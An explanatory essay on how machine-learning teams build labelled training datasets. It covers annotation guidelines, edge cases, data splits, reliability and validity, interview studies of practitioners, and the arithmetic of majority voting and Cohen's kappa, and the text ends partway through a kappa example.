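# How machine-learning teams build training datasets, and where the process breaks down

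## What a training dataset is and who builds it

A training dataset is a collection of examples that a machine-learning model uses, instead of rules written by engineers, to learn a task such as finding tumours on scans or turning speech into text. Engineers run the examples through the model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the answers in the dataset, hoping it will do as well on new cases. The model's behaviour therefore depends on which examples people chose to collect and which answers they attached to them. Datasets range in size from a few hundred photographs to a large part of the public web.

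### A small example: scratches on phones

A company that buys used phones by post might want a model that finds scratches on the casing from sellers' photographs, so that it can make an offer before the phone arrives.

Annotation, or labelling, means adding information to raw data so that a model can learn from it. The person who does this, by naming, rating or writing something, is an annotator. For example, given a photograph of the back of a black phone with a pale line near the camera, an annotator draws a rectangle around the line and labels it "scratch".

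Without shared instructions, two annotators will soon label differently. One boxes every hairline scratch, while the other ignores any she wouldn't see at arm's length. So the team writes an annotation guideline, a set of instructions on which label to give, including in unclear cases. For the phones, it might begin, "Box any scratch longer than five millimetres, cover its whole length, and ignore dust." Real guidelines look much like this. In *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark* (2026), a paper on shampoo-bottle defects, the box has to cover the visible extent of a scratch, and annotators avoid splitting one connected defect into several boxes.

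The length cut-off is a common teaching example. Fortune (2022) used it to explain the ideas of Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who urges engineers to spend more effort on data. In that example, a model needs fewer pictures if all annotators use the same cut-off than if each uses their own. *Data-Centric AI Development*, a column on small datasets, also uses scratches as an example, and its author's first step with only 1,000 examples is to make sure the labels are consistent.

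No guideline covers everything. An edge case is an item that the guideline doesn't clearly settle, such as a phone with a scratch on its transparent protective film, where the casing underneath may be perfect. *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 machine-learning practitioners, one of whom described a project on phone defects. Three of the 19 said that annotators often send in edge cases nobody had foreseen, and that a new rule must not contradict labels already finished. Ng advises giving the same image to several people to see where they differ. The system's designer then either picks the right label or discards the example. Discarding it cleans up the training data, but sellers will still send photographs of phones with film on them.

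*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts the causes of disagreement between annotators by what would fix them. An annotator who overlooks a scratch has made an error, and feedback may help. If the guideline does not cover protective film, the problem is ambiguity, and someone has to rewrite the guideline. If the photograph is too blurred to show a scratch, labelling it is impossible, and better instructions will not help. The distinction can also affect whether annotators are paid. The paper cites research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators because of it.

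Once the photographs have labels, the team divides them. Out of 10,000, it might put 8,000 into the training set, from which the model learns. Another 1,000 form the validation set, which engineers use during development to compare versions of the model and choose settings. The last 1,000 are the test set, which the team holds back until the end to measure the finished model, because a model can score well on familiar pictures by memorising them. Even if the team divides the photographs at random, the same phone can turn up in both the training and test sets, and the test then partly measures the model's memory of that phone.

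In a real case much like the example, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026, *PhoneValue-Bench*) built a dataset from the records of a phone-resale business. Its training part holds 278,748 images from 21,550 orders, with rough captions that the team never treats as correct answers. Annotators with warehouse training labelled the 335 orders in the test set under a written guideline, so the most careful labelling went into a very small share of the data. The team checked that no order number or identical image file appeared in both parts, but acknowledges that this check cannot catch a cropped or re-shot photograph.

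### Ground truth, reliability and validity

Ground truth is the answer that a dataset treats as correct, though that answer may be wrong. In the data of Deng and colleagues, each test order has two sets of answers, one that annotators drew from the seller's photographs and one from diagnostic screenshots and intake forms. The two sets conflict over the severity of the damage on 12.1% of the orders. The team resolved conflicts by using the photographs for some fields and the screenshots and forms for others. That is a sensible way to run a test, but it does not establish what condition each phone was in.

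A gold label is a label, usually from an expert, used as the standard for checking other labels. Deng and colleagues had two annotators independently label about a tenth of the orders, and a senior inspector settled the differences. Only one person labelled each of the remaining orders. The inspector had to rule on about 7.4% of the doubly labelled items, mostly because the damage was on the border between two grades or a side view was missing.

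Reliability, or consistency, is whether repeating the labelling would give the same result. Teams usually judge it by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label, often corrected for matches that would happen by chance. Teams could also ask the same annotator to relabel items a month later, but hardly any do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported this check.

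Validity is whether the labels capture the concept they are meant to capture. The five-millimetre rule could produce nearly perfect agreement without producing valid labels. The company wants to know how much a scratch lowers the price, and a deep four-millimetre gouge beside the camera may lower it more than a long, faint line, but every annotator would skip the gouge. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement does not guarantee validity. They aimed for it anyway because they felt that outsiders would not accept their labels without it.

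### Four kinds of data

The phone photographs form a labelled dataset for one task, and most of the older advice on annotation is about this kind of data. Teams that build large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, also need other kinds of data.

Language-model developers begin with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Nobody labels each item, because the model learns to predict the next piece of each text and the text itself supplies the answer. People choose which sources to take and which pages to discard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, distinguishes several sources of data for such models: public datasets and web crawls, records of how customers use the company's products, licensed material, new work by people, and synthetic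 data, which a model or simulator generates.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training shapes its behaviour with a much smaller dataset. (The boundary between the two stages is not sharp. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) includes a "mid-training" stage in its exercise on building a chatbot.) Some post-training data consists of example answers, which a person writes and the model learns to imitate. Some consists of preference ratings, in which a person reads two answers and marks the better one. Some consists of rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person writes for scoring a model's answer. A rubric for a question about replacing a phone battery might require a warning against puncturing the cell. The rest consists of tasks with automatic checks, such as a programming problem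 with a set of tests. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass.

Writing a model answer is still annotation, but the annotator has to decide what a good answer would be, rather than record something in a picture as when drawing a box. Harvey and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators is not necessarily meaningful for preferences or newly written material, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers. A large language model can also serve as an LLM annotator, labeling in place of a person or alongside one, but its ratings are the wrong data, however sensible they look, if the purpose is to learn what people prefer.

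The remaining kind is the test set. The phone model's test set came from the same pile of photographs. Language-model teams often use separate, published collections of questions, and a training corpus that includes much of the web may already contain the questions and their answers. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

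### Who decides what

The client is whoever will use or pay for the model. They decide what the model is for, how much to spend and which mistakes matter most. One engineer told Cha and colleagues that, given what users expected of a defect detector, missing a defect was worse than raising a false alarm, and his team tested its models accordingly.

The machine-learning engineer turns that purpose into a task, deciding whether the model should draw boxes or just answer yes or no, and what score the team will use to judge it. When results disappoint, the engineer also works out whether the model, the data or the guideline is at fault. A data manager writes the guideline, recruits and trains the annotators, and answers their questions. The domain expert, such as a warehouse inspector who knows worn phones, decides what counts as damage and how to settle the hard cases.

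Annotators have the least formal authority over a dataset, deciding one item at a time, but they settle everything that the guideline leaves open. Almost all the practitioners in the study by Cha and colleagues thought that annotators largely determine the quality of the data. Many annotators work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for the teams that train models. Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor as two such vendors. The vendor decides who does the work and is often the first to check it.

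*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which presents a dataset of damage to civil infrastructure, describes fairly clearly how the roles fit together. A vendor labelled the images under extensive guidelines and checked its own work. In-house reviewers, trained by domain experts, then checked 10% of each batch and accepted the batch or sent it back. The team had considered having several annotators label each image but found this unworkable, because a majority vote among non-experts cannot replace an expert's judgment. *3CAD* (2025), which presents a dataset of defects in electronic products, kept checking closer to the annotators, with daily evaluations and a team leader who reviewed their work. Smaller projects often combine the roles. Nine of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had both managed annotation and done it themselves.

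### Why the process is hard to see

Papers mostly describe the finished dataset rather than how it was built. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, drew a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from across the sciences, published between 2013 and 2018, and found 45 that appeared to use new human labels. Of these, 42% gave no information about who the labellers were, 49% none about their instructions, and 84% none about their training. The researchers note that they could see only what the papers reported. A team may have trained its labellers well and left that out for lack of space, and a reader can't distinguish it from a team that did not train them.

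Companies disclose even less. Eight of the 13 developers in the index by Wan and colleagues disclosed none of five basic facts about their data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, any outside access to it, or enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to withhold this information. But IBM earned every point on data, so some of the secrecy is a choice. "Open" models are only a partial exception, since the word usually means anyone can download the trained model. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

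Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to publish a summary of training content, which began to apply on 2 August 2025 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026), and California has a similar law. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that such summaries cover what a dataset contains but leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. The phone company's summary, for example, would give the number and source of the photographs but omit the five-millimetre rule and the argument that led to it.

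Evidence about how teams work comes from several kinds of sources, each with limits. Interviews bring out reasons and dilemmas, but only from people who are willing and free to talk. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) interviewed just 12 practitioners, some of whom skipped questions because of confidentiality agreements. *Going public* (2023) relied on 47 personal invitations, and many of its interviewees already cared about the topic. Statistical theory shows exactly what agreement between annotators implies, but only under assumptions that real annotators may not meet. Researchers who do fieldwork watch the job itself and notice habits that no interviewee would think to mention, though only at the few sites that let them in. Contractors can describe work that AI companies keep confidential, but they rarely learn what became of it. Published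 recipes detail the steps a developer chose to release and tend to include little about what failed. An audit can count the errors in a finished dataset but usually can't trace how they got there. Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because the researcher changes one thing and measures the result, but cost often confines them to small models or a single task.

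## The steps practitioners report and the dilemmas they face

Finished datasets rarely show why a team chose one kind of label over another, so researchers usually have to ask. Cha and colleagues, five researchers at the South Korean company Upstage, asked 19 practitioners about the whole process of making a hand-labelled dataset. They found the participants through their own contacts, developer communities and schools. The participants came from 13 organisations and had between two and 13 years of experience. Ten were AI research engineers, four were doctoral students, only one was a data manager, and none took part as an annotator.

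Each participant picked a task they knew, such as reading credit cards or recognising speech, and drew the pipeline for its dataset on an online worksheet. The worksheet had a row of boxes for the main steps, with space underneath for each step's tasks and worries. Participants explained their reasoning in Korean as they filled it in. The interviewers then asked which parts need a person and what help a beginner would need. They limited the exercise to unstructured data (images, sound and free text) and to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because this kind of work leaves more for people to do.

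The researchers extracted about 90 actions, many of them overlapping, from more than 30 hours of recordings and merged them into 14 tasks. They arranged the tasks under six steps taken from earlier publications. They also tagged transcript passages with 284 short codes, such as "requires domain knowledge", and grouped the codes into 39 sub-themes and then three themes: trade-offs caused by limited money and time, the difficulty of getting many different people to work consistently, and reliance on intuition and experience.

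### From requirements to deployment

These are the six steps and 14 tasks, in the order in which Cha and colleagues put them.

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Data design | Identify what the service requires; define the model's task |
| Raw data collection and exploration | Survey possible sources; collect the data; explore it |
| Data construction | Define the labelling scheme; plan the annotation; annotate; validate the labels |
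| Data preparation | Preprocess and split the data |
| Model training and evaluation | Train and evaluate a model; decide what to fix; revise the data |
| Deployment | Deploy the model and maintain it |

Teams start by considering the service that will use the model. A doctoral student who had built a product classifier for a supermarket robot said that shops differ in their layout, how they arrange products and how much they put on the shelves, all of which may affect the model. Photographs from one shop would therefore be poor training data for a model used in another. The team then defines the task by specifying the model's inputs and outputs. An engineer who worked on credit cards would first ask whether hand-written rules could do the job, since collecting data takes time and money. If they can't, the team estimates how much data it needs, and can look at how others handled a similar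 problem.

The team next surveys possible sources. It checks technical details such as image resolution, looks for copyright and ethical problems, and asks whether each source represents the whole domain. An engineer working on film reviews gave the example of DCInside, describing it as the Korean website with the most community traffic. A model trained only on text from DCInside would probably learn insults and sexist remarks, though the site is tempting because it has the most text. After choosing its sources, the team crawls, buys or creates the data. It removes duplicates and broken links, and deletes or masks private details.

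Someone then has to inspect the collected data. On a project to find defects in electronic products, the team used the images to work out which marks were defects and which were harmless background. They inspected every image if there were few enough, and otherwise a subset. They wanted plenty of images of both defective and normal products, since a model needs examples of each.

Even tidying the data at this stage can change what the labels measure. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed was preparing websites' terms of service for crowdworkers to rate for clarity. Stripping out the web formatting would remove the bold type and font sizes, which affect clarity, but leaving the code in would make the text hard to read.

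The labelling scheme sets the form of each annotation. To teach a model to find text in images, annotators can mark each piece of text with a point at its centre or draw a box around it. Boxes cost more, but one engineer preferred them because the team could calculate their centres and reuse the labels for a model that needed only centres. Centre points can't be converted into boxes because they don't record the size of the text. Another participant wanted categories that cover every item without overlapping, so that each item has exactly one right label.

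At this stage, the team also chooses how to score the model, because a badly chosen score can hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are defective. A model that passes all 1,000 is right 98% of the time but finds no defects. One engineer's team therefore concentrated on false negatives, the faulty products that the model passes. Some participants thought it critical to build the test set before the rest of the dataset, and two said the test set should closely resemble the real world.

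To plan the annotation, a team decides whether to hire annotators, use a crowdsourcing service or do the labelling itself. The budget limits the time available, and the time determines how many annotators the team needs. Two participants had written their own annotation software because nothing available suited their projects. All ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 described having to choose their annotators. By then, teams also had to decide whether to use an AI annotator. Some interviewees found that AI made fewer errors than people, but that its errors were harder to explain. Two also faced the problem of keeping crowdworkers from using language models to do the work.

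During annotation, managers try not to overload annotators, who become slower and less consistent when tired. The data manager in the study by Cha and colleagues also told annotators which services would use their labels, and thought this made them more motivated and productive. If a suitable model exists, teams can use it to label the data first and then have people correct its labels, which participants found much faster than labeling from scratch.

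Participants validated labels by comparing annotators or checking the results by hand. One engineer measured inter-annotator agreement, and another compared labels to find annotators whose work was noisy. A data scientist working on fashion images had a good annotator or the engineers check the other annotators' labels.

When a team splits its data into training, validation and test sets, a random split may be good enough if the dataset is large. With a small dataset, it can leave a rare category out of one of the sets altogether. If eight of 1,000 images show a rare defect and the team draws 100 images at random for testing, there is about a 43% chance that the test set won't contain any of the eight. The engineer working on credit cards often split the data by hand, going through the images one by one, so that the test set would represent the cases he or she wanted to evaluate. This covers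 rare cases better, but the test score then depends on one person's view of which cases matter, and it no longer estimates how the model would do on a random sample.

Teams often train several models on the same data, or try a small sample before using all of it. Three participants looked for items where the model disagreed with the label, and sometimes found that the model was right. Finding bad labels this way takes little effort, but it misses any mistake that the model has learned to repeat. The team then decides what to fix. Eight participants suggested collecting more of the kinds of items the model gets wrong, if the team knows what those are. Seven mentioned updating the guideline and, if necessary, redefining the categories.

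After a team deploys its model, new data from users may differ from anything in the training set. Two participants said the team may need to inspect this data and plan another round of collection.

### Where the work loops back

All 19 participants described the work as iterative and said a team may have to return to an earlier step at any point, not only after testing a model. The team can revise the guideline when it finds a new edge case, and can revise the list of categories or look for another data source when a model makes mistakes.

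Going back to an earlier step adds work that the table doesn't show. Suppose the phone company decides halfway through that scratches on protective film don't count. Someone must then find the labelled photographs that show phones with film on them, or the dataset will contain labels made under two different rules. To avoid confusion, participants kept track of versions of the data as it changed.

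Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) describe in *RE for AI in Practice* what happens when teams fail to do this. They held 19 interviews at six companies and four research organisations about annotating the images and laser scans used to train self-driving cars' software to recognise what is on the road. One interviewee could not work out which version of the annotations had caused a problem. Another described having to send finished batches back for correction after adding a new property to the labels. Interviewees wanted each batch to carry the version number of the guideline its annotators had followed, so that the team would know what to redo after a change.

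### Three conflicts

Some of the difficulties that participants described to Cha and colleagues were choices between two things that a team would like to have.

Three participants described a conflict between saving money now and making labels that the team can reuse. Labels designed for several models cost more at first, while a narrower format is quicker but may be useless for the next project. The choice depends on whether there will be a next project. For example, a team that pays for boxes but only ever needs centre points gains nothing from the extra expense. The engineer working on film reviews still thought a reusable format would be worth the effort if the dataset grew large.

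Saving money can also lead to poor work that someone has to redo. One person told Saeeda and colleagues that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. This is a single estimate, and people are more likely to remember savings that caused problems than savings that didn't.

Two participants in the study by Cha and colleagues described a conflict between speed and validity. An accurate labelling scheme may be complicated, and annotators slow down when they have many distinctions to remember. The doctoral student with the supermarket robot had reduced the number of label types to speed up the work, knowing that the labels would be less valid. For example, annotators would work faster with one label for all of a brand's yoghurts than with one for each flavour, but the robot would not learn to tell strawberry from peach. This wouldn't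 matter if the robot only had to count the pots on the shelf, so whether a simpler scheme is less valid depends on what the client wants from the model.

Teams can also save time on checking. Saeeda and colleagues heard that manual checks fell from 10% of the labels to 5% under deadline pressure, and that annotators skipped edge cases to meet quotas. Skipping is worse than it sounds because the hard cases go unlabeled, and the annotators' agreement on the rest makes the labels look better.

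The data manager interviewed by Cha and colleagues described a conflict between consistency and validity. Annotators will agree more often if a guideline tells them exactly how to handle ambiguous items, but if it forces one answer on every subjective case, some of those answers will misrepresent the items.

One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed had faced this conflict while labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. People in court interrupt one another, so her team found it hard to tell whether an exchange contained one reference to a woman's sex life or three. They decided to label longer stretches of text because they expected this to raise agreement. An exchange with three references then counted once. Someone who saw only the agreement score would think the dataset had improved, but she considered the change a real loss, because a remark that listeners hear five times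 has more effect than one they hear once.

Three people in the same study had items they considered truly ambiguous but needed a single label for each for their planned use of the data, so better instructions would not have helped them.

Interviewees in both newer studies also mentioned the length of the guideline. A data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that a guideline cannot be concise and still cover every detail. Their example of a vague definition is one that leaves unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A team can easily write a rule for this, but annotators might next ask about a police officer directing traffic or someone climbing out of a parked van, and each new rule gives them more to read.

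### What practitioners do about them

Participants in the study by Cha and colleagues most often mentioned pilots, small trials before the main work, as a way to reduce the cost of mistakes. They used pilots for different purposes. An engineer working on hate speech had people label a small amount of data to find problems and edge cases early. The data scientist working with fashion images trained a model on a small sample and used its output to find faults in the data. An engineer working on translation used public datasets to check whether more data would improve the model before starting to build a dataset.

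A pilot is good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a tenth of the items raise a question that the guideline doesn't answer, a pilot of 200 items will contain about 20 of them. If only one item in 1,000 raises it, the same pilot has about an 18% chance of containing one, although a dataset of 100,000 would contain about 100. Teams therefore still need a way to handle new cases during the main work, and three participants said that nobody can prepare for every case.

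Several other remedies pass one person's knowledge on to the rest of the team. Participants needed them because the people who make a dataset often know very different things. The engineer working on translation had helped make test sets in languages that nobody on the team could read. The data scientist working on fashion thought that someone who knew the field could say in advance whether "casual" and "minimal" clothing differed clearly. Without that knowledge, a team might find out only after paying for the labels.

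Written guidelines left gaps, so participants added examples. An engineer working on medical documents also showed annotators a recording of someone doing the task, so that they could see where that person looked and in what order. The engineer said that the labels became more consistent and that annotators began to report similar kinds of edge cases. That may be a good sign, but annotators who learn from the same recording may also copy that person's bad habits and overlook the same things. Another participant wanted several people to write the guideline, to keep one author's biases out of it.

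Four participants stressed constant and prompt communication with annotators. An annotator who waits two days for an answer has to stop or guess, and a guess may affect hundreds of items before anyone corrects it. The engineer working on phone defects also adjusted each annotator's workload individually instead of giving everyone as much as possible.

Participants also revised the guideline and the data together. They trained a model, looked at which categories it confused, and changed the categories or instructions before labelling more data. This works well when the confusion reveals an unclear definition. But if a model can't tell two kinds of defect apart, the team can merge them into one category. If it merges them in the test set too, the score will go up even though the model has learned nothing new. The higher score is meaningful only if the client doesn't need to tell the two defects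 apart.

Teams can also control cost by stopping collection when more data no longer helps. After making a first version of a dataset, one doctoral student looked for the point where extra examples brought little improvement and used it to decide how much more to collect. The engineer working on film reviews had data managers and engineers write down the problem, the format and the score of a first model so that the finished dataset would be easy to reuse.

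The participants believed, with good reason, that their remedies helped, but the interviews can't measure how much a training video or a quick answer improved the labels.

### Tacit knowledge

Participants in the study by Cha and colleagues thought that a good dataset depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and find hard to put into rules. The engineer working on credit cards said that people who have trained many models develop a gut feeling for what will go wrong. Others said they had learned by looking at a lot of data, and that no textbook replaced this.

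They relied on it most when judging a model. An engineer can't tell from an accuracy score exactly what the model is good at, and a model can be very confident and wrong. Two participants used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. On a phone photograph, the colour might fall on a reflection next to the scratch. The engineer still has to decide whether the labels are bad, the dataset has too few reflections, or that photograph is odd.

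Cha and colleagues report no participant who had a method for predicting which data would improve a model. A speech recognition engineer said that "foreseeing what data gives a good model is what we all dream of". The doctoral student with the supermarket robot occasionally had some sense of which data would help, but wanted to know how improving the data improves the model.

Participants gave several reasons why this is hard. Data contains too many variables to predict a model's behaviour as one might predict that of ordinary software. Covering everything that might turn up in the real world is also hard. Even the boxes on printed forms differ in shape, and people may tick, cross or fill them. Two participants added that nobody should fully trust the ground truth, because people made it. So when a score improves after a change to the data, the engineer may not know which part of the change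 was responsible. Cha and colleagues concluded that the field needs a way to measure data quality without training a model.

What practitioners call intuition may be partly experience and partly habit. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked with data for language models. All of them judged data by looking through a few examples in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten and perhaps some from the middle. If one example in 20 is faulty, a random sample of ten will contain no faulty examples about 60% of the time, and the first ten in a file aren't a random sample.

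The ten interviewees agreed that quality was their biggest problem but disagreed about what quality meant. They knew that their way of checking data tended to confirm what they already believed. Model developers looked at the training data only when a model did something surprising, so a fault that made a model behave as expected could go unnoticed. The interviews lasted half an hour each and covered a single company, a large one with its own teams for building data tools. People there relied on personal judgment too, which suggests that this reliance isn't limited to hand-labelled images.

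### How much weight the study can bear

The main weakness of the study by Cha and colleagues is that it has nothing to compare the interviews with. The researchers asked participants to assume they were making a dataset for a model the public would use, and to say what steps they go through. People who answer such a question tend to describe how a project ought to go, for example by including a pilot even if their last project skipped it. Saeeda and colleagues asked about problems instead, and heard about a team that had skipped early planning to save money and later found that it had covered edge cases poorly.

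*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study about data quality and European regulation, acknowledges the same limit, noting that interviews record what people perceive and that watching them work would give richer evidence.

A sample of 19 people from the researchers' networks is enough to find out what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. Many of the findings rest on only a few of these people. Three described the conflict between short-term cost and reuse, two described the one between speed and validity, and only the data manager described the one between consistency and validity. The others may have agreed that these conflicts exist without mentioning them. The trial transcripts described to Harvey and colleagues make the data manager's account more believable, because they come from a different country and a different kind of work.

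The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The interviewers asked which parts of the work require tacit knowledge, so it isn't surprising that tacit knowledge became one of the three themes. The detailed stories about confusing heatmaps and hand-made splits are better evidence that practitioners rely on it than the theme is.

The same caution applies to the six steps. Cha and colleagues took them from earlier publications and sorted the participants' actions into them. Harvey and colleagues divide annotation into four stages (designing the task, managing annotators, assessing quality, and improving or settling the labels), but they also took these from the literature and used them to plan their interviews. The two studies therefore can't independently confirm that the work falls into such steps. The 14 tasks are better supported, because the researchers derived them from what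 participants wrote and said.

The study covers only supervised learning, and Cha and colleagues acknowledge that people may be involved differently in other kinds of machine learning. A team making a pretraining corpus still has to choose sources, remove duplicates and inspect the data. But nobody labels each page, so most of what participants said about training and managing annotators doesn't apply.

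### What earlier studies found

Two older interview studies provide a partial check on this picture. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied teams in which domain experts did the labelling. Some teams fixed their labels in advance, some expected to revise them, and some improvised. *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, a later summary of this research, reports that improvising teams changed both their labels and their way of labelling suddenly and without a plan. Clients sometimes imposed new requirements after a team had completed a set of labels. These findings support what the 19 practitioners said about going back, and the clients' late requirements add a cause that a better pilot would not have removed.

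Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who used software that automates parts of machine learning. They divided the work in roughly the same order, but in less detail, into preparing data, modelling, and everything afterwards, from evaluation to deployment. Participants estimated that they spent about half their time preparing data, and they did about 80% of the tasks in that stage by hand. Cha and colleagues cite this study for the claim that practitioners spend "over half" their time on data, which is slightly more than the study found.

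People in the field often cite a higher figure, saying that data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data. The blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?* (2020) looks for the origin of this figure in surveys by Crowdflower, a company that sold data labelling. When the 2016 survey asked what data scientists spend the most time doing, 60% was for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it. These add up to nearly 80%, but they appear to be shares of people who named each activity rather than shares of working time. A survey of more than 23,000 data professionals by Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, gave about 40% for gathering and cleaning data combined, according to Business Over Broadway's *How do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects?* (2019).

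None of these figures measures annotation time. "Preparing data" in the study by Xin and colleagues includes collecting, cleaning and reformatting it, and only four of the 16 participants reported any labelling. Two labelled data themselves, partly because it gave them a feel for the data, and the other two used crowdworkers, whose hours don't appear in the estimate.

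## How cost, scale, consistency and validity trade off in labelling

Simple arithmetic can show some of the conflicts that practitioners describe. Suppose a team has $6,000 to label online comments as "hate" or "not hate", at $0.10 a label. That buys 60,000 labels, enough to label 60,000 comments once each, 20,000 three times or 12,000 five times. The simplest way to combine several labels for the same comment is majority vote, which keeps the answer that most annotators gave.

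### What extra votes buy

Suppose three annotators label each comment, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently, so one person's mistake on a comment doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384 because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

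With five annotators, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are. Those chances are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to 94.2%. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. If n annotators (an odd number) are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

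where k is the number of annotators who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

| Labels per comment | Comments | Correct after voting | Wrong answers left in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 80% | 12,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 89.6% | 2,080 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 94.2% | about 695 |

The effect of majority voting depends on how accurate the annotators are. If each is right 70% of the time, three votes raise accuracy to 78.4%. At 90%, three votes raise it to 97.2%, and Sheng and colleagues note that going from three to 11 adds little. If annotators are right only 40% of the time, three votes lower accuracy to 35.2%.

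The best way to spend the $6,000 also depends on what the labels are for. In a test set, a wrong label penalises a model for a right answer. A perfect model would score only about 80% on single labels, so five votes per comment are easier to justify there. In a training set, scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, and 60,000 comments will include more of the rare kinds than 12,000. In simulations, Sheng and colleagues found that repeated labelling improved the model in some cases but not others.

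So far the comments themselves have been free. If each one costs $0.40 to obtain and clean, a comment with one label costs $0.50 and a comment with three costs $0.70. The budget then covers 12,000 comments labelled once or about 8,570 labelled three times. Tripling the labels reduces the number of comments by 29% instead of two-thirds. Repeated labelling is therefore more attractive when examples are expensive to obtain, as medical scans are, than when a team can copy text from a website.

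A team can also save money by asking for a third label only when the first two differ. At 80% accuracy, two annotators differ on 32% of comments, so the average comment needs 2.32 labels. This is exactly as accurate as collecting three labels for every comment, but the same budget covers about 25,900 comments instead of 20,000.

The choice is harder when annotators differ in accuracy. Suppose three people are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the best annotator alone, and costs three times as much. If their accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only 91% of the time, so the team would do better to use the best annotator alone, provided it knows who that is.

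### Mistakes that survive any number of votes

All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but a bad guideline leads them to make the same ones. Suppose the guideline tells annotators to ignore anything phrased as a joke, and 10% of the comments are hateful jokes. Every annotator who follows it will label those comments "not hate". If annotators label eight in nine of the other comments correctly, a single label is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority vote of three is now right only 86.9% of the time, and a majority of five 89.0%. Even a thousand votes would not get past 90%, because every annotator mislabels the jokes.

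Political theorists study a version of this problem through jury theorems, which concern how often a majority is right. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that this conclusion fails in almost all real applications because voters share causes of error, such as misleading evidence. In one of their examples, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on security footage, so adding jurors does not make an acquittal more likely. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups can still do better than small ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

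Majority voting can raise label accuracy only to roughly the share of items on which a typical annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. On the remaining items, extra votes make the result less accurate. If a confusing instruction leaves annotators right only 40% of the time on some comments, one label is more likely to be right than a majority vote of five.

The team needs someone who can judge the comments without relying on the guideline. If an expert charges $5 a comment, checking 200 random comments costs $1,000, a sixth of the budget. The sample should contain about 20 of the hateful jokes, which is enough to reveal the faulty rule. The same money would buy 10,000 more labels made under the current guideline, but they wouldn't show that the rule is wrong.

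### Agreement corrected for chance

Most teams don't have the true answers and so measure agreement instead. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each label 90% of comments "not hate" without reading them will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula as

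kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

where A_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rate but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative.

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. They both say "hate" on five, both say "not hate" on 85, and disagree on the other 10, with each saying "hate" on five of those. They agree on 90 comments, so A_o is 0.90. Each says "hate" ten times in total, so A_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

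The manager finds this too low and adds a rule that any slur counts as hate. On the same 100 comments, both annotators now say "hate" on 18 and "not hate" on 80. They disagree on the other two, with each saying "hate" on one, so they agree on 98%. Each says "hate" 19 times in total, so A_e is 0.19² + 0.81² = 0.692, and kappa rises to about 0.94.

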